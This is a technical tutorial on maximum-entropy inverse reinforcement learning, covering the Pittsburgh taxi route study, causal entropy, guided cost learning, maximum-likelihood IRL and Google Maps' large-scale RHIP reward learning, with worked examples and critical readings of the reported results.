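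## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on Pittsburgh taxi routes

Apprenticeship learning gave the commuter two different policies that matched the feature averages equally well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolve this ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the expert's averages. This is the distribution that spreads its probability most evenly while still matching them.

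The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed this principle in 1957. A more lopsided distribution would favor some paths over others without support from the averages. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) adds a justification from game theory. Suppose an adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the averages, and the predictor receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the actual outcome. Predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst expected penalty.

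### Why the probabilities are exponential

Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a path $\tau$, such as its miles of highway and its number of left turns. We want the probabilities $P(\tau)$ that maximize the entropy

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$$

subject to two conditions. The average features must equal the expert's, $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The usual technique, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a number to each condition: a weight in $w$ for each feature, and $\lambda$ for the total probability. At the maximum, every path satisfies

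$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot f(\tau')}$$

The product $w \cdot f(\tau)$ is the path's total reward under the weights $w$, so the multipliers are reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely. The expert no longer has to be optimal, because worse routes have a lower probability but never zero.

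The partition function $Z(w)$ is a sum over every possible path, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Most of the work in maximum-entropy IRL goes into computing or avoiding this sum.

### Finding the weights

The weights that satisfy the matching condition are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. Under the formula above, the average log probability of the demonstrated paths is

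$$L(w) = w\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(w)$$

Differentiating $\log Z(w)$ gives $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau)$, the learner's own expected features. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau)$$

or expert feature counts minus learner feature counts. If the expert drives more highway miles than the learner, the highway weight goes up. When the counts agree, the gradient is zero and learning stops, so the guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved for matched features still applies. As long as actions have certain outcomes, $L$ has no local peaks in which a gradient method could get stuck.

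The projection algorithm uses this difference as the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL adds it to the existing weights, so the weights keep their values once the difference reaches zero.

For the commuter's three routes, we start with zero weights, so each route has probability one third and the learner's average features are (0.5, 0.5). The gradient is (0.7, 0.3) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.2, −0.2). Adding it to the weights changes the probabilities to 40% for the highway, 27% for the streets and 33% for the mixed route.

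This example is small enough to solve directly. Only the difference $d$ between the two weights matters, because the features of every route add up to 1. Relative to the streets, the highway has weight $e^d$ and the mixed route has $e^{d/2}$. Writing $x = e^{d/2}$, the condition that the highway share averages 0.7 becomes

$$\frac{x^2 + 0.5x}{x^2 + x + 1} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 1.897, \quad d \approx 1.28$$

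| Policy | Highway | Streets | Mixed | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, starting from the streets | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Projection, starting from the mixed route | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.97 |
| The commuter's own frequencies | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Maximum entropy | 55% | 15% | 29% | 1.41 |

All four policies have average features (0.7, 0.3). The maximum-entropy policy uses every route and does not depend on the starting point, but it overestimates how often the commuter takes the mixed route. That route's features are exactly halfway between those of the other two, so no choice of weights can represent a dislike of switching between road types. Adding a feature for switches would let the model reproduce the commuter's 60%, 20% and 20% split exactly.

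### The backward and forward passes

A city has far too many paths to list, and their number grows exponentially with length. Algorithm 1 of Ziebart and colleagues gets the learner's feature counts without listing them. The backward pass gives each state a number $Z(s)$, starting with 1 at the possible end states and repeatedly applying

$$Z_a(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{w\cdot\phi(s)}\, Z(s'), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a Z_a(s)$$

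With all weights at zero and certain outcomes, $Z(s)$ simply counts the paths from $s$ to the end. Other weights make it a weighted count, in which good paths count for more. The probability of each action is its share of the count:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Z_a(s)}{Z(s)}$$

The forward pass places all the probability at the start and pushes it through the policy, one step at a time:

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

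Adding $D_t(s)$ over all steps gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the learner's feature counts. The algorithm then updates the weights with one gradient step and repeats both passes.

Both passes use the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so the algorithm requires a fully known dynamics model. It takes no environment steps, but every gradient step requires sweeps over all the states. On a network with 900,000 transitions, passes of 100 steps in each direction would take about 180 million updates per gradient step for a single destination. The same inner loop slowed apprenticeship learning, although here the planner is softened, and it becomes a serious obstacle on a road map of the whole world.

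### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how drivers choose routes. The traces spanned 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers fitted them to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 demonstrations, and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

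The road network had over 300,000 states, each a road segment, and 900,000 actions, each a move from one segment to the next. Every action had a certain outcome: a driver who turned left ended up on the road to the left. Costs stopped once the driver reached the destination, so each destination defined a slightly different decision problem. All the problems shared one set of weights, so trips across the city could be pooled.

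Ziebart and colleagues described each path with 22 features, which covered the miles on each type of road, in each speed range and with each number of lanes, and the number of transitions of each kind (straight, left, right, hard left and hard right). To save computation, they summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of every path up to some length, which also limited the number of loops.

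Each model then received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route. The table shows how much of the distance the prediction shared with the driver's actual route, how many trips matched over at least 90% of their distance, and, for the models that assign probabilities to routes, the average log probability of the actual routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with a 90% match | Log probability |
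|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, seeks a reward under which the demonstrated path scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin. It works poorly when no such reward exists, for example because drivers are inconsistent or respond to things the features leave out. The action-based model assigns probabilities to individual turns rather than whole paths.

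Maximum entropy had a statistically significant advantage on every measure, but the size of the advantage depended on the competitor. It reached a 90% match on about 730 more of the 7,403 trips than predicting the fastest route did, and on about 165 more than the better action-based prediction did. Its advantage over the action-based model was more substantial in log probability. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route nearly three times as much probability as the action-based model did.

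The weights can also be interpreted as driving time. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds by fixing the speed on interstates at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment then counted as 1.4 extra seconds, so a route made up of many short streets scored worse than a simpler one of equal length.

Full probabilities also allow predictions that a single best route can't give. Suppose a taxi has traveled from $A$ to $B$ and we want to know where it is going. Bayes' rule gives

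$$P(\text{destination} \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(\text{destination})\,\frac{Z(B \to \text{destination})}{Z(A \to \text{destination})}$$

up to a factor that is the same for every destination. In one example, a taxi heading west was taking a very inefficient route to any of three destinations in the east, so almost all the probability went to the other two.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the model's features. The distance matched rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips had a 90% match. This was a larger gain than the switch from an action-based model to maximum entropy had brought. Markov models, which predict the next turn from how often drivers have made it before, matched about 62% of the distance. All these results concern prediction, since no car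 followed the learned policy, and there was no true reward to check the weights against.

### Label bias and overlapping routes

The action-based model gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward of the best path that begins with that action. This looks almost identical to the maximum-entropy rule. Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference with an example of three equally good routes from $A$ to $B$. One route has its own road out of $A$, and the other two share a road before splitting.

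At $A$, the action-based model gives each of the two roads 50%, because their best routes are equally good. The road shared by two routes then splits its 50% at the fork, so the three routes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Maximum entropy gives each route one third. Its $Z_a(s)$ sums over all the routes that follow an action, so the shared road receives two thirds.

This problem is called label bias, a term from research on labeling sequences such as the words of a sentence. It can even make a worse route the most likely. If the separate route's reward is 0.3 lower than that of each of the other two, the action-based model still gives it a probability of 43%, against 29% for each of the others. Maximum entropy gives it 27% and each of the others 36%.

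Treating every path equally also has a drawback, which *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) illustrates with a nearly identical map where the two routes that share a road separate only for a short final stretch. A driver might well regard them as one route with a trivial variation, in which case the sensible split is 50%, 25% and 25%, not one third each.

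In the commuter example, if the mixed route has two versions that differ by a single block, the model counts them as two routes. Refitting the model to the same averages then raises the mixed route's total probability from 29% to 42% and the weight difference from 1.28 to 1.69, although the commuter's behavior has not changed.

Mai and colleagues add a learned number $\mu(s)$ for each state, which scales the benefit of having several options there. At a fork with two equally good roads, maximum entropy adds $\log 2$ to the value of reaching the fork, and their generalized model adds $\mu(s)\log 2$. Setting $\mu(s)$ to 1 gives one third to each route, and values near 0 approach the 50%, 25% and 25% split. The generalized model recovered rewards and trajectories better than standard maximum entropy on real taxi data and on a gridworld. So the right probabilities depend on how distinct drivers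 consider the routes, and the 22 road features contain no information about that.

### When actions have random outcomes

Road networks are an easy case because a driver's actions nearly always have the intended result. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) imagined drawing the outcome of every action in every state in advance. Given one such draw, nothing is random and the exponential formula applies. Averaging over all possible draws is intractable, so they assumed that the randomness has little effect on behavior and that $Z$ is the same for every draw. The result is

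$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

An example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis shows how this can fail. A safe path always reaches a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives the safe path a weight of $e^1$, the successful shortcut $\tfrac12 e^1$ and the failed shortcut $\tfrac12 e^{-100}$, which is almost zero. The shortcut therefore gets a third of the probability. A learner that took the shortcut a third of the time would end in the bad state on one run in six, for an average reward of about −16.

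The formula treats luck as something the learner can buy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe an agent that chooses its next state and pays a penalty of $\log P(s' \mid s,a)$ for ignoring the real odds. In this example, certain success costs only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Entropy offers another way to see the problem. The entropy of a whole path has two parts:

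$$\text{path entropy} = \text{entropy of the outcomes} + \text{entropy of the action choices}$$

A learner that maximizes the sum gains by seeking out unpredictable parts of the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the part of the sum that comes from the environment "bonus entropy".

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey maximize only the entropy of the action choices, where each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on later outcomes. They call this causal entropy:

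$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Maximizing it subject to the same feature-matching condition leads to the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

$Q$ is the value of taking an action, and $V$ is the value of being in a state. Ordinary value iteration has the same form but sets $V(s)$ to the largest $Q(s,a)$. The log of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. It is close to the largest value when one action is far better than the rest, and exceeds that value by $\log 2$ when two actions tie.

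The correction changes how $Q$ handles the next state. The 2008 formula in effect uses $\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$, which a single good outcome can dominate, and this gives the shortcut a value of 0.31. The causal version uses the plain average of $V(s')$, which is −49.5, so the probability of choosing the shortcut drops from one third to about $10^{-22}$. The two versions are identical when outcomes are certain, as in the taxi model, so the correction does not change the taxi results.

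Causal entropy changes only the planner. Learning still alternates between a backward pass, a forward pass and a step along the difference in feature counts, and still requires a known model. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared causal entropy with the older treatment of randomness in a simulated chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid, where attempted moves could fail. The learner had five 40-step trajectories from each of six versions of the game, and the causal model predicted the agents' next actions consistently better.

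They also tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy 100-step demonstrations of hovering. Maximum-margin planning produced a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller optimized for the cost that the causal model learned did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

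Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a further approximation in the 2008 algorithm. Its two passes do not compute the exact gradient when outcomes are random, which Ziebart confirmed to them. The shortcut shows why, because the path formula gives the bad ending almost no probability, while the forward pass uses the real odds and gives it one sixth.

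Snoswell and colleagues derived exact passes, which recovered rewards better in their experiments. In the worst case, the time per gradient step is proportional to the square of the number of states times the number of actions times the path length. They also gave the 2008 formula a rigorous basis by showing that it is the feature-matching distribution closest to the environment's randomness. Computing the formula exactly does not remove its optimism about luck, which is part of the formula itself.

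### Estimating the partition function from rollouts

A robot arm has continuous joint angles and meets objects of unknown weight and friction, so nobody can sweep over its states or look up its transition probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate $Z$ from sampled rollouts instead. If $q(\tau)$ is the probability with which the current policy produces a rollout $\tau$, and $c(\tau)$ is the rollout's cost, then

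$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some rollouts more often than others. This technique, importance sampling, works well only if the policy often produces the paths that contribute most to the sum.

With the weights found above, the three routes contribute 3.60 (highway), 1.90 (mixed) and 1 (streets) to $Z$, so $Z$ is about 6.5. If the sampling policy takes the streets 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, a streets sample gives an estimate of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, and a highway sample gives 3.60/0.05 = 72. In ten trips there is a 35% chance of sampling only the streets, in which case the estimate of $Z$ is 1.1. A policy that already follows the maximum-entropy probabilities gives the correct 6.5 on every trip.

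Guided cost learning therefore improves the policy and the cost together:

1. The robot runs its current policy a few times.
2. The new rollouts join all the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm updates the cost to make the demonstrations more probable, using the rollouts to estimate $Z$.
4. It improves the policy slightly for the new cost and returns to step 1.

For the last update, the algorithm fits simple local models of the dynamics to the latest rollouts and limits how far the policy can change. Importance sampling corrects for an imperfect policy, so the algorithm does not need to solve the full planning problem before each change to the cost function.

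The cost function is a neural network, which removes the need for hand-picked features but makes the reward even more ambiguous. To restrict the cost function, Finn and colleagues added one penalty for abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory and another for cost that stops falling as a demonstration approaches its goal.

The guided cost learning experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, which people gave by guiding the robot's arm. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack, where a hand-written cost function had produced movements fast enough to crack a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded on every trial after 90 sampled rollouts, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that samples from a fixed distribution, never succeeded with 100.

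In the other task, the robot had to locate a cup by camera and pour almonds into it. For two positions of the cup, guided cost learning used 75 and 130 rollouts and succeeded 84.7% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the earlier method. With a simpler cost function that had no neural network, the robot never succeeded. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the learned cost function, success fell to 34%. The cost function was accurate only near the rollouts used to learn it, so for hard tasks they recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost function.

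Guided cost learning thus needs only rollouts from the start state, the weakest useful form of access, and it can run on the physical machine. However, the quality of its gradient depends on which rollouts the policy produces. Gleave and Toyer point out that the method also relies on the 2008 path formula, which is sound only when outcomes are certain. That assumption is tolerable for a precise robot arm, but less so for a task where chance affects the outcome. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, still describes the partition function as the main computational challenge.

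### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, avoid estimating $Z$ altogether. They start from the likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft Bellman policy for a reward $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ may be the parameters of a neural network. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, they prove, maximizing this likelihood is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. For any reward, the gradient keeps the familiar form:

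$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is just the feature vector, and this is expert feature counts minus learner feature counts once more.

The second average requires the best policy for the current reward, which would normally mean solving the inner loop. Zeng and colleagues instead take a single policy-improvement step, then adjust the reward by comparing one expert trajectory with one fresh rollout from the resulting policy. That policy isn't the best one for the current reward, but it can stay close to the best one if the reward changes slowly enough. They prove that the average squared gradient falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations, so halving the bound takes four times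 as many iterations, each with its own rollout. The algorithm approaches the best possible weights for a linear reward, but for a neural network it may approach only a point where the gradient is zero.

The proof also assumes that the learner can compute the exact value of every action in every state. In practice, Zeng and colleagues approximate these values with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from environment steps. They tested the resulting algorithm on simulated robots, using one expert trajectory per task. The table gives average total rewards. Soft actor-critic also trained the policy for generative adversarial imitation.

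| Task | Behavioral cloning | Generative adversarial imitation | Maximum-likelihood IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

With so little data, cloning barely worked, while maximum-likelihood IRL reached between 80% and 98% of the expert's score. Its lead over other recent methods was smaller. Among them, f-IRL, which also learns a reward, scored within 9% of it on every task and beat it on Half-Cheetah. A version of maximum-likelihood IRL whose reward depends only on the state performed about as well, and it can learn from demonstrations that don't record the expert's actions.

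Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned on one four-legged body to train a policy for a disabled version of that body. The policy scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. Maximum-likelihood IRL needs no dynamics model and no resets to chosen states, but it needs new rollouts throughout training, which Zeng and colleagues name as its main limitation.

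## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the Google Maps road network

The Google Maps network has about 200 million road segments, while each gradient step in the Pittsburgh taxi study swept over a network of about 300,000. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to the Google Maps network using 110 million recorded trips, with another 10 million for validation. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters. As far as they know, theirs is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

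As in the taxi study, the map supplies the full dynamics model, so training takes no environment steps. The computation goes into planning, which has to be repeated for each destination whenever the reward changes.

### Learning a reward instead of a policy

The demonstrations were de-identified trips by people using Google Maps navigation over a two-week period. Barnes and colleagues dropped trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, and divided the rest by date into training and evaluation sets. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometers long and included about 100 road segments. A smaller dataset covered trips on two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters.

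Barnes and colleagues tried several kinds of reward. A linear reward with 3,900 parameters weighs features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. A neural network with 144,000 parameters can combine the same features in nonlinear ways. A third reward gives every edge of the graph (each permitted move from one segment to the next) its own adjustable number, for 360 million parameters in total. A penalty keeps these numbers close to zero unless the trip data supports changing them. The largest model adds the neural network's output to each edge's own number. Training started from existing hand-tuned costs.

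Learning a policy would have been awkward, because the best turn depends on the destination. A table of rewards needs only one entry per edge, whereas a table of action probabilities needs one for every combination of segment, turn and destination, and 200 million segments already make $4 \times 10^{16}$ pairs of segment and destination.

Using the rewards also takes little compute. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google computes every edge's reward in advance and stores the results. When someone asks for directions, a fast graph search finds the route with the highest total reward without running the neural network.

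### Dividing and compressing the map

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model and trips, so that they could train the models in parallel. Barnes notes that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area because training has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end.

Separate models can also pick up local preferences. Barnes and colleagues tested the rewards learned in each of five cities on the other four. In Syracuse, New York, the rewards from Barcelona lost 9.1% in accuracy compared with Syracuse's own. Syracuse's rewards lost only 0.2% in Barcelona, and Nottingham's did slightly better there than the local ones.

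Within each region, a table lists the exits from every road segment. All rows have the same length, so segments with few exits get blank entries, and one complicated junction widens the whole table. Splitting that junction into several simpler ones makes the table narrower without changing any route. A segment with a single exit offers the driver no decision, so merging it with the next segment and adding their features shortens the table. The merge is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural network, because the network's reward for the summed features is not the sum of its rewards for the separate segments.

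Together, splitting and merging reduced the number of nodes in the test cities from about 124,000 to 85,000 and the width of the table from 4.9 to 3. The table became 58% smaller, training ran 2.7 times as fast, and accuracy hardly changed. In Bekasi, Indonesia, a format with no blank entries was 50 times slower.

### Starting the backward pass near its solution

The backward pass computes $Z(s)$, the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all paths from segment $s$ to the destination. If $z$ is the list of these sums and the matrix $A$ contains $e^{r(i,j)}$ for every permitted move from $i$ to $j$, each sweep is a multiplication:

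$$z \leftarrow Az$$

The sweeps can stop when multiplying $z$ by $A$ no longer changes it, which makes $z$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue 1. Repeated multiplication, or power iteration, is a standard way to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. It takes fewer rounds if it starts close to that eigenvector.

The original algorithm starts with 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. Each sweep carries information back by one segment, so the start of a 100-segment trip stays at zero for the first 99 sweeps, unless a path with fewer segments exists. Barnes and colleagues' version, MaxEnt++, starts each segment at the value of its best single path:

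$$\underbrace{\mathbf{1}[s = \text{destination}]}_{\text{original start}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_\tau e^{r(\tau)}}_{\text{MaxEnt++ start}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_\tau e^{r(\tau)}}_{Z(s)}$$

If three paths lead from $s$ to the destination, with rewards of −1, −2 and −2, then $Z(s)$, the sum of the exponentials of these rewards, is $e^{-1} + 2e^{-2} \approx 0.64$. The original algorithm starts its estimate of $Z(s)$ at 0, while MaxEnt++ starts at $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, the term for the best path. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computes this term quickly. MaxEnt++ trained 16% faster than the original, with no loss of accuracy.

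Road networks contain loops, so $Z(s)$ sums over infinitely many paths. The sum is finite only if the weight of each path falls faster with length than the number of paths grows. Suppose every segment has two onward roads, each with a reward of −1. Adding a segment doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by 0.37, so the total weight changes by a factor of 0.74 and the sum is finite. With rewards of −0.5, the factor is 1.21 and the sum is infinite. In general, this factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the part of $A$ that excludes the destination. Barnes and colleagues prove that the training loss is finite if this eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. They saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and managed them by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

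They also tried Arnoldi iteration, a more sophisticated way to find eigenvectors, but it was numerically unstable. A path of 100 segments with a reward of −1 each has a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The policy depends on ratios of numbers this small, and an error that is negligible near the destination can be much larger than the numbers themselves. Power iteration can avoid this problem by working with logarithms, but the Arnoldi software had no logarithmic version.

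### Planning carefully for the next few segments

Receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP) saves more work by weighing alternative paths only near the demonstrated route. Its planning horizon, $h$, is the number of segments over which it does so. For each trip, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route to the destination from every segment.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, $h$ sweeps of the backward pass produce a policy with random choices.
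3. From each segment of the demonstrated trip, the algorithm follows this policy for $h$ moves and then takes the best route to the destination.
4. It compares these rollouts with ones that begin with the driver's actual next move, and adjusts the reward to make the driver's moves more probable.

RHIP reduces to older methods at particular values of $h$. With $h = 0$, it compares the driver's trip with the single best route, which is maximum-margin planning if the reward includes the margin. With $h = 1$, it is Bayesian IRL, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, which uses the same rule as the action-based model in the taxi study. With $h = \infty$, it is MaxEnt++.

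The label-bias example, in which two of three equally good routes share a road before splitting, also shows the effect of the horizon. If the split is one segment ahead, $h = 1$ gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the two that share a road 25% each, while $h = 2$ gives each route one third. A fork adds to the value of the road leading to it only if the fork is fewer than $h$ segments away.

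Barnes and colleagues compared horizons and found that $h = 10$ gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than standard maximum entropy. They suggest that drivers consider all the options nearby and approximate the rest of the trip. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the differences in accuracy were small.

### How often the routes matched

Accuracy is the percentage of held-out trips that the highest-reward route matches segment for segment. Training the worldwide model took a lot of computation, so Barnes and colleagues first compared methods in nine metropolitan areas. The fastest route matched 40.3% of car trips and 45.1% of two-wheeler trips. Their main baseline, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.7% and 44.8%. The table shows the results for the learned rewards.

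| Method | Planning horizon | Cars, linear reward | Cars, largest reward | Two-wheelers, largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin planning | 0 | 42.4% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 45.2% | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | 2, 10 or 100 | 45.5% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy | Unlimited | 45.2% | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The size of the reward model mattered far more than the choice among the last three methods. RHIP gained 4.8 percentage points on car trips when it used the largest reward model instead of the linear one, but it led maximum entropy by only 0.23 points. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's leads over the next-best methods statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They consider these p-values conservative because all the methods made predictions for the same trips. Maximum-margin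 planning was clearly worse, and Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) add in the preprint that its training was unstable.

The worldwide model used RHIP with the largest reward model and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Barnes and colleagues report that it matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, a relative gain of 15.9%. The gain was 3% in Sydney, 10% in Boston, 24% in Karachi and 43% in Kyoto.

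Barnes describes a 24.1% gain for two-wheelers as global too, but the two-wheeler results cover only the nine metropolitan areas. The two-wheeler baseline was also weak, since its hand-tuned penalties matched slightly fewer trips than the fastest route did.

Exact match is a strict test because one wrong segment makes the whole route fail. Barnes and colleagues also measured overlap, the number of segments two routes share divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap worldwide rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a smaller gain than the nearly seven-point rise in exact matches, so many of the newly matched trips probably had a nearly correct route already.

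### Rewards that correct the map

Some of the learned rewards reflect errors in the map data more than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Google Maps had therefore been sending drivers on a long, narrow detour. In the trip data, drivers used the gated road without trouble, so training raised its reward. In Spokane, the map marked a segment as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and training gave it a large negative reward.

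Both changes improve the directions but make the reward harder to interpret. The gate's reward reflects an error in the map, not a preference for gates. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb errors in the data, constraints on travelers and the effects of congestion. Such a reward may predict today's routes well but predict poorly after a new toll or road closure.

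A model could also match routes better while giving worse probabilities. For cars, replacing RHIP's linear reward with a separate number for each edge raised accuracy from 45.5% to 49.3%. But the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives drivers' actual routes less probability, rose from 3.9 to 26.7. Adding the neural network brought it down to 2.9. Google Maps needs only the highest-reward route, so poor probabilities do little harm there. They would matter more for a task such as guessing a taxi's destination from its path so far.

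### Route matches and driver satisfaction

The study measured whether a suggested route matched the one a driver took, not whether drivers were satisfied. To connect the two, Hartert, Barnes and Abueg (2021), in *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assume that people, taken together, tend to travel on routes that are optimal by their own standards. Barnes and colleagues accept that even after careful filtering, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travelers want.

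This assumption is harder to defend because the demonstrations came from people who were already following directions. Tran and colleagues point out that routes selected by a platform may not reflect the population's preferences. A driver may follow a suggested route without liking it, and the trip still counts as a demonstration.

Showing different routes to randomly chosen users would give stronger evidence. Barnes mentions live experiments of this kind and reports "intuitive wins" for users, but gives no figures. Google can't release the trip data because of user privacy, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation.

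The planning model also leaves out congestion caused by the system's route suggestions. It uses fixed travel-time predictions based on past traffic, so a road's predicted travel time stays the same however many drivers the system sends down it. Tran and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of a policy change requires recomputing both the routes and the traffic.

### Later accounts

Barnes and colleagues hoped to add personalized routes, changing travel-time predictions, and walking and cycling. Later accounts discuss related ideas but don't report an extension of RHIP. In March 2025, Carbune and Feuz proposed in *Large Reasoning Models for Route Planning in a Digital Map* that a language model trained to reason could adjust road costs using reviews, comments and photos. Its training reward would come from comparing estimated travel times with actual ones. In April 2025, Arora and Kuznetsov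 described Google's research on traffic measurement, simulation and routing in *Introducing Mobility AI*, but did not mention IRL.

*Waze's latest update is all about Gemini* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, made its route suggestions more personal in July 2026. Barnes and colleagues had similar personalization in mind, but this does not establish that Waze uses their method.

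## Generative adversarial imitation in simulated robot bodies

Google's planner could sweep over the road network because the map lists where every move leads. No such list exists for a walking robot, whose joints move continuously and whose feet hit the ground at countless angles. But a physics simulator can still run a policy and return the resulting motion, which is all that generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs from the simulator.

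Most of the computation in IRL goes to finding a cost function, but researchers often judge the result by the policy trained on that function. Ho and Ermon arrived at GAIL by asking how to characterize that policy mathematically and whether a learner could reach it without first solving for the cost function.

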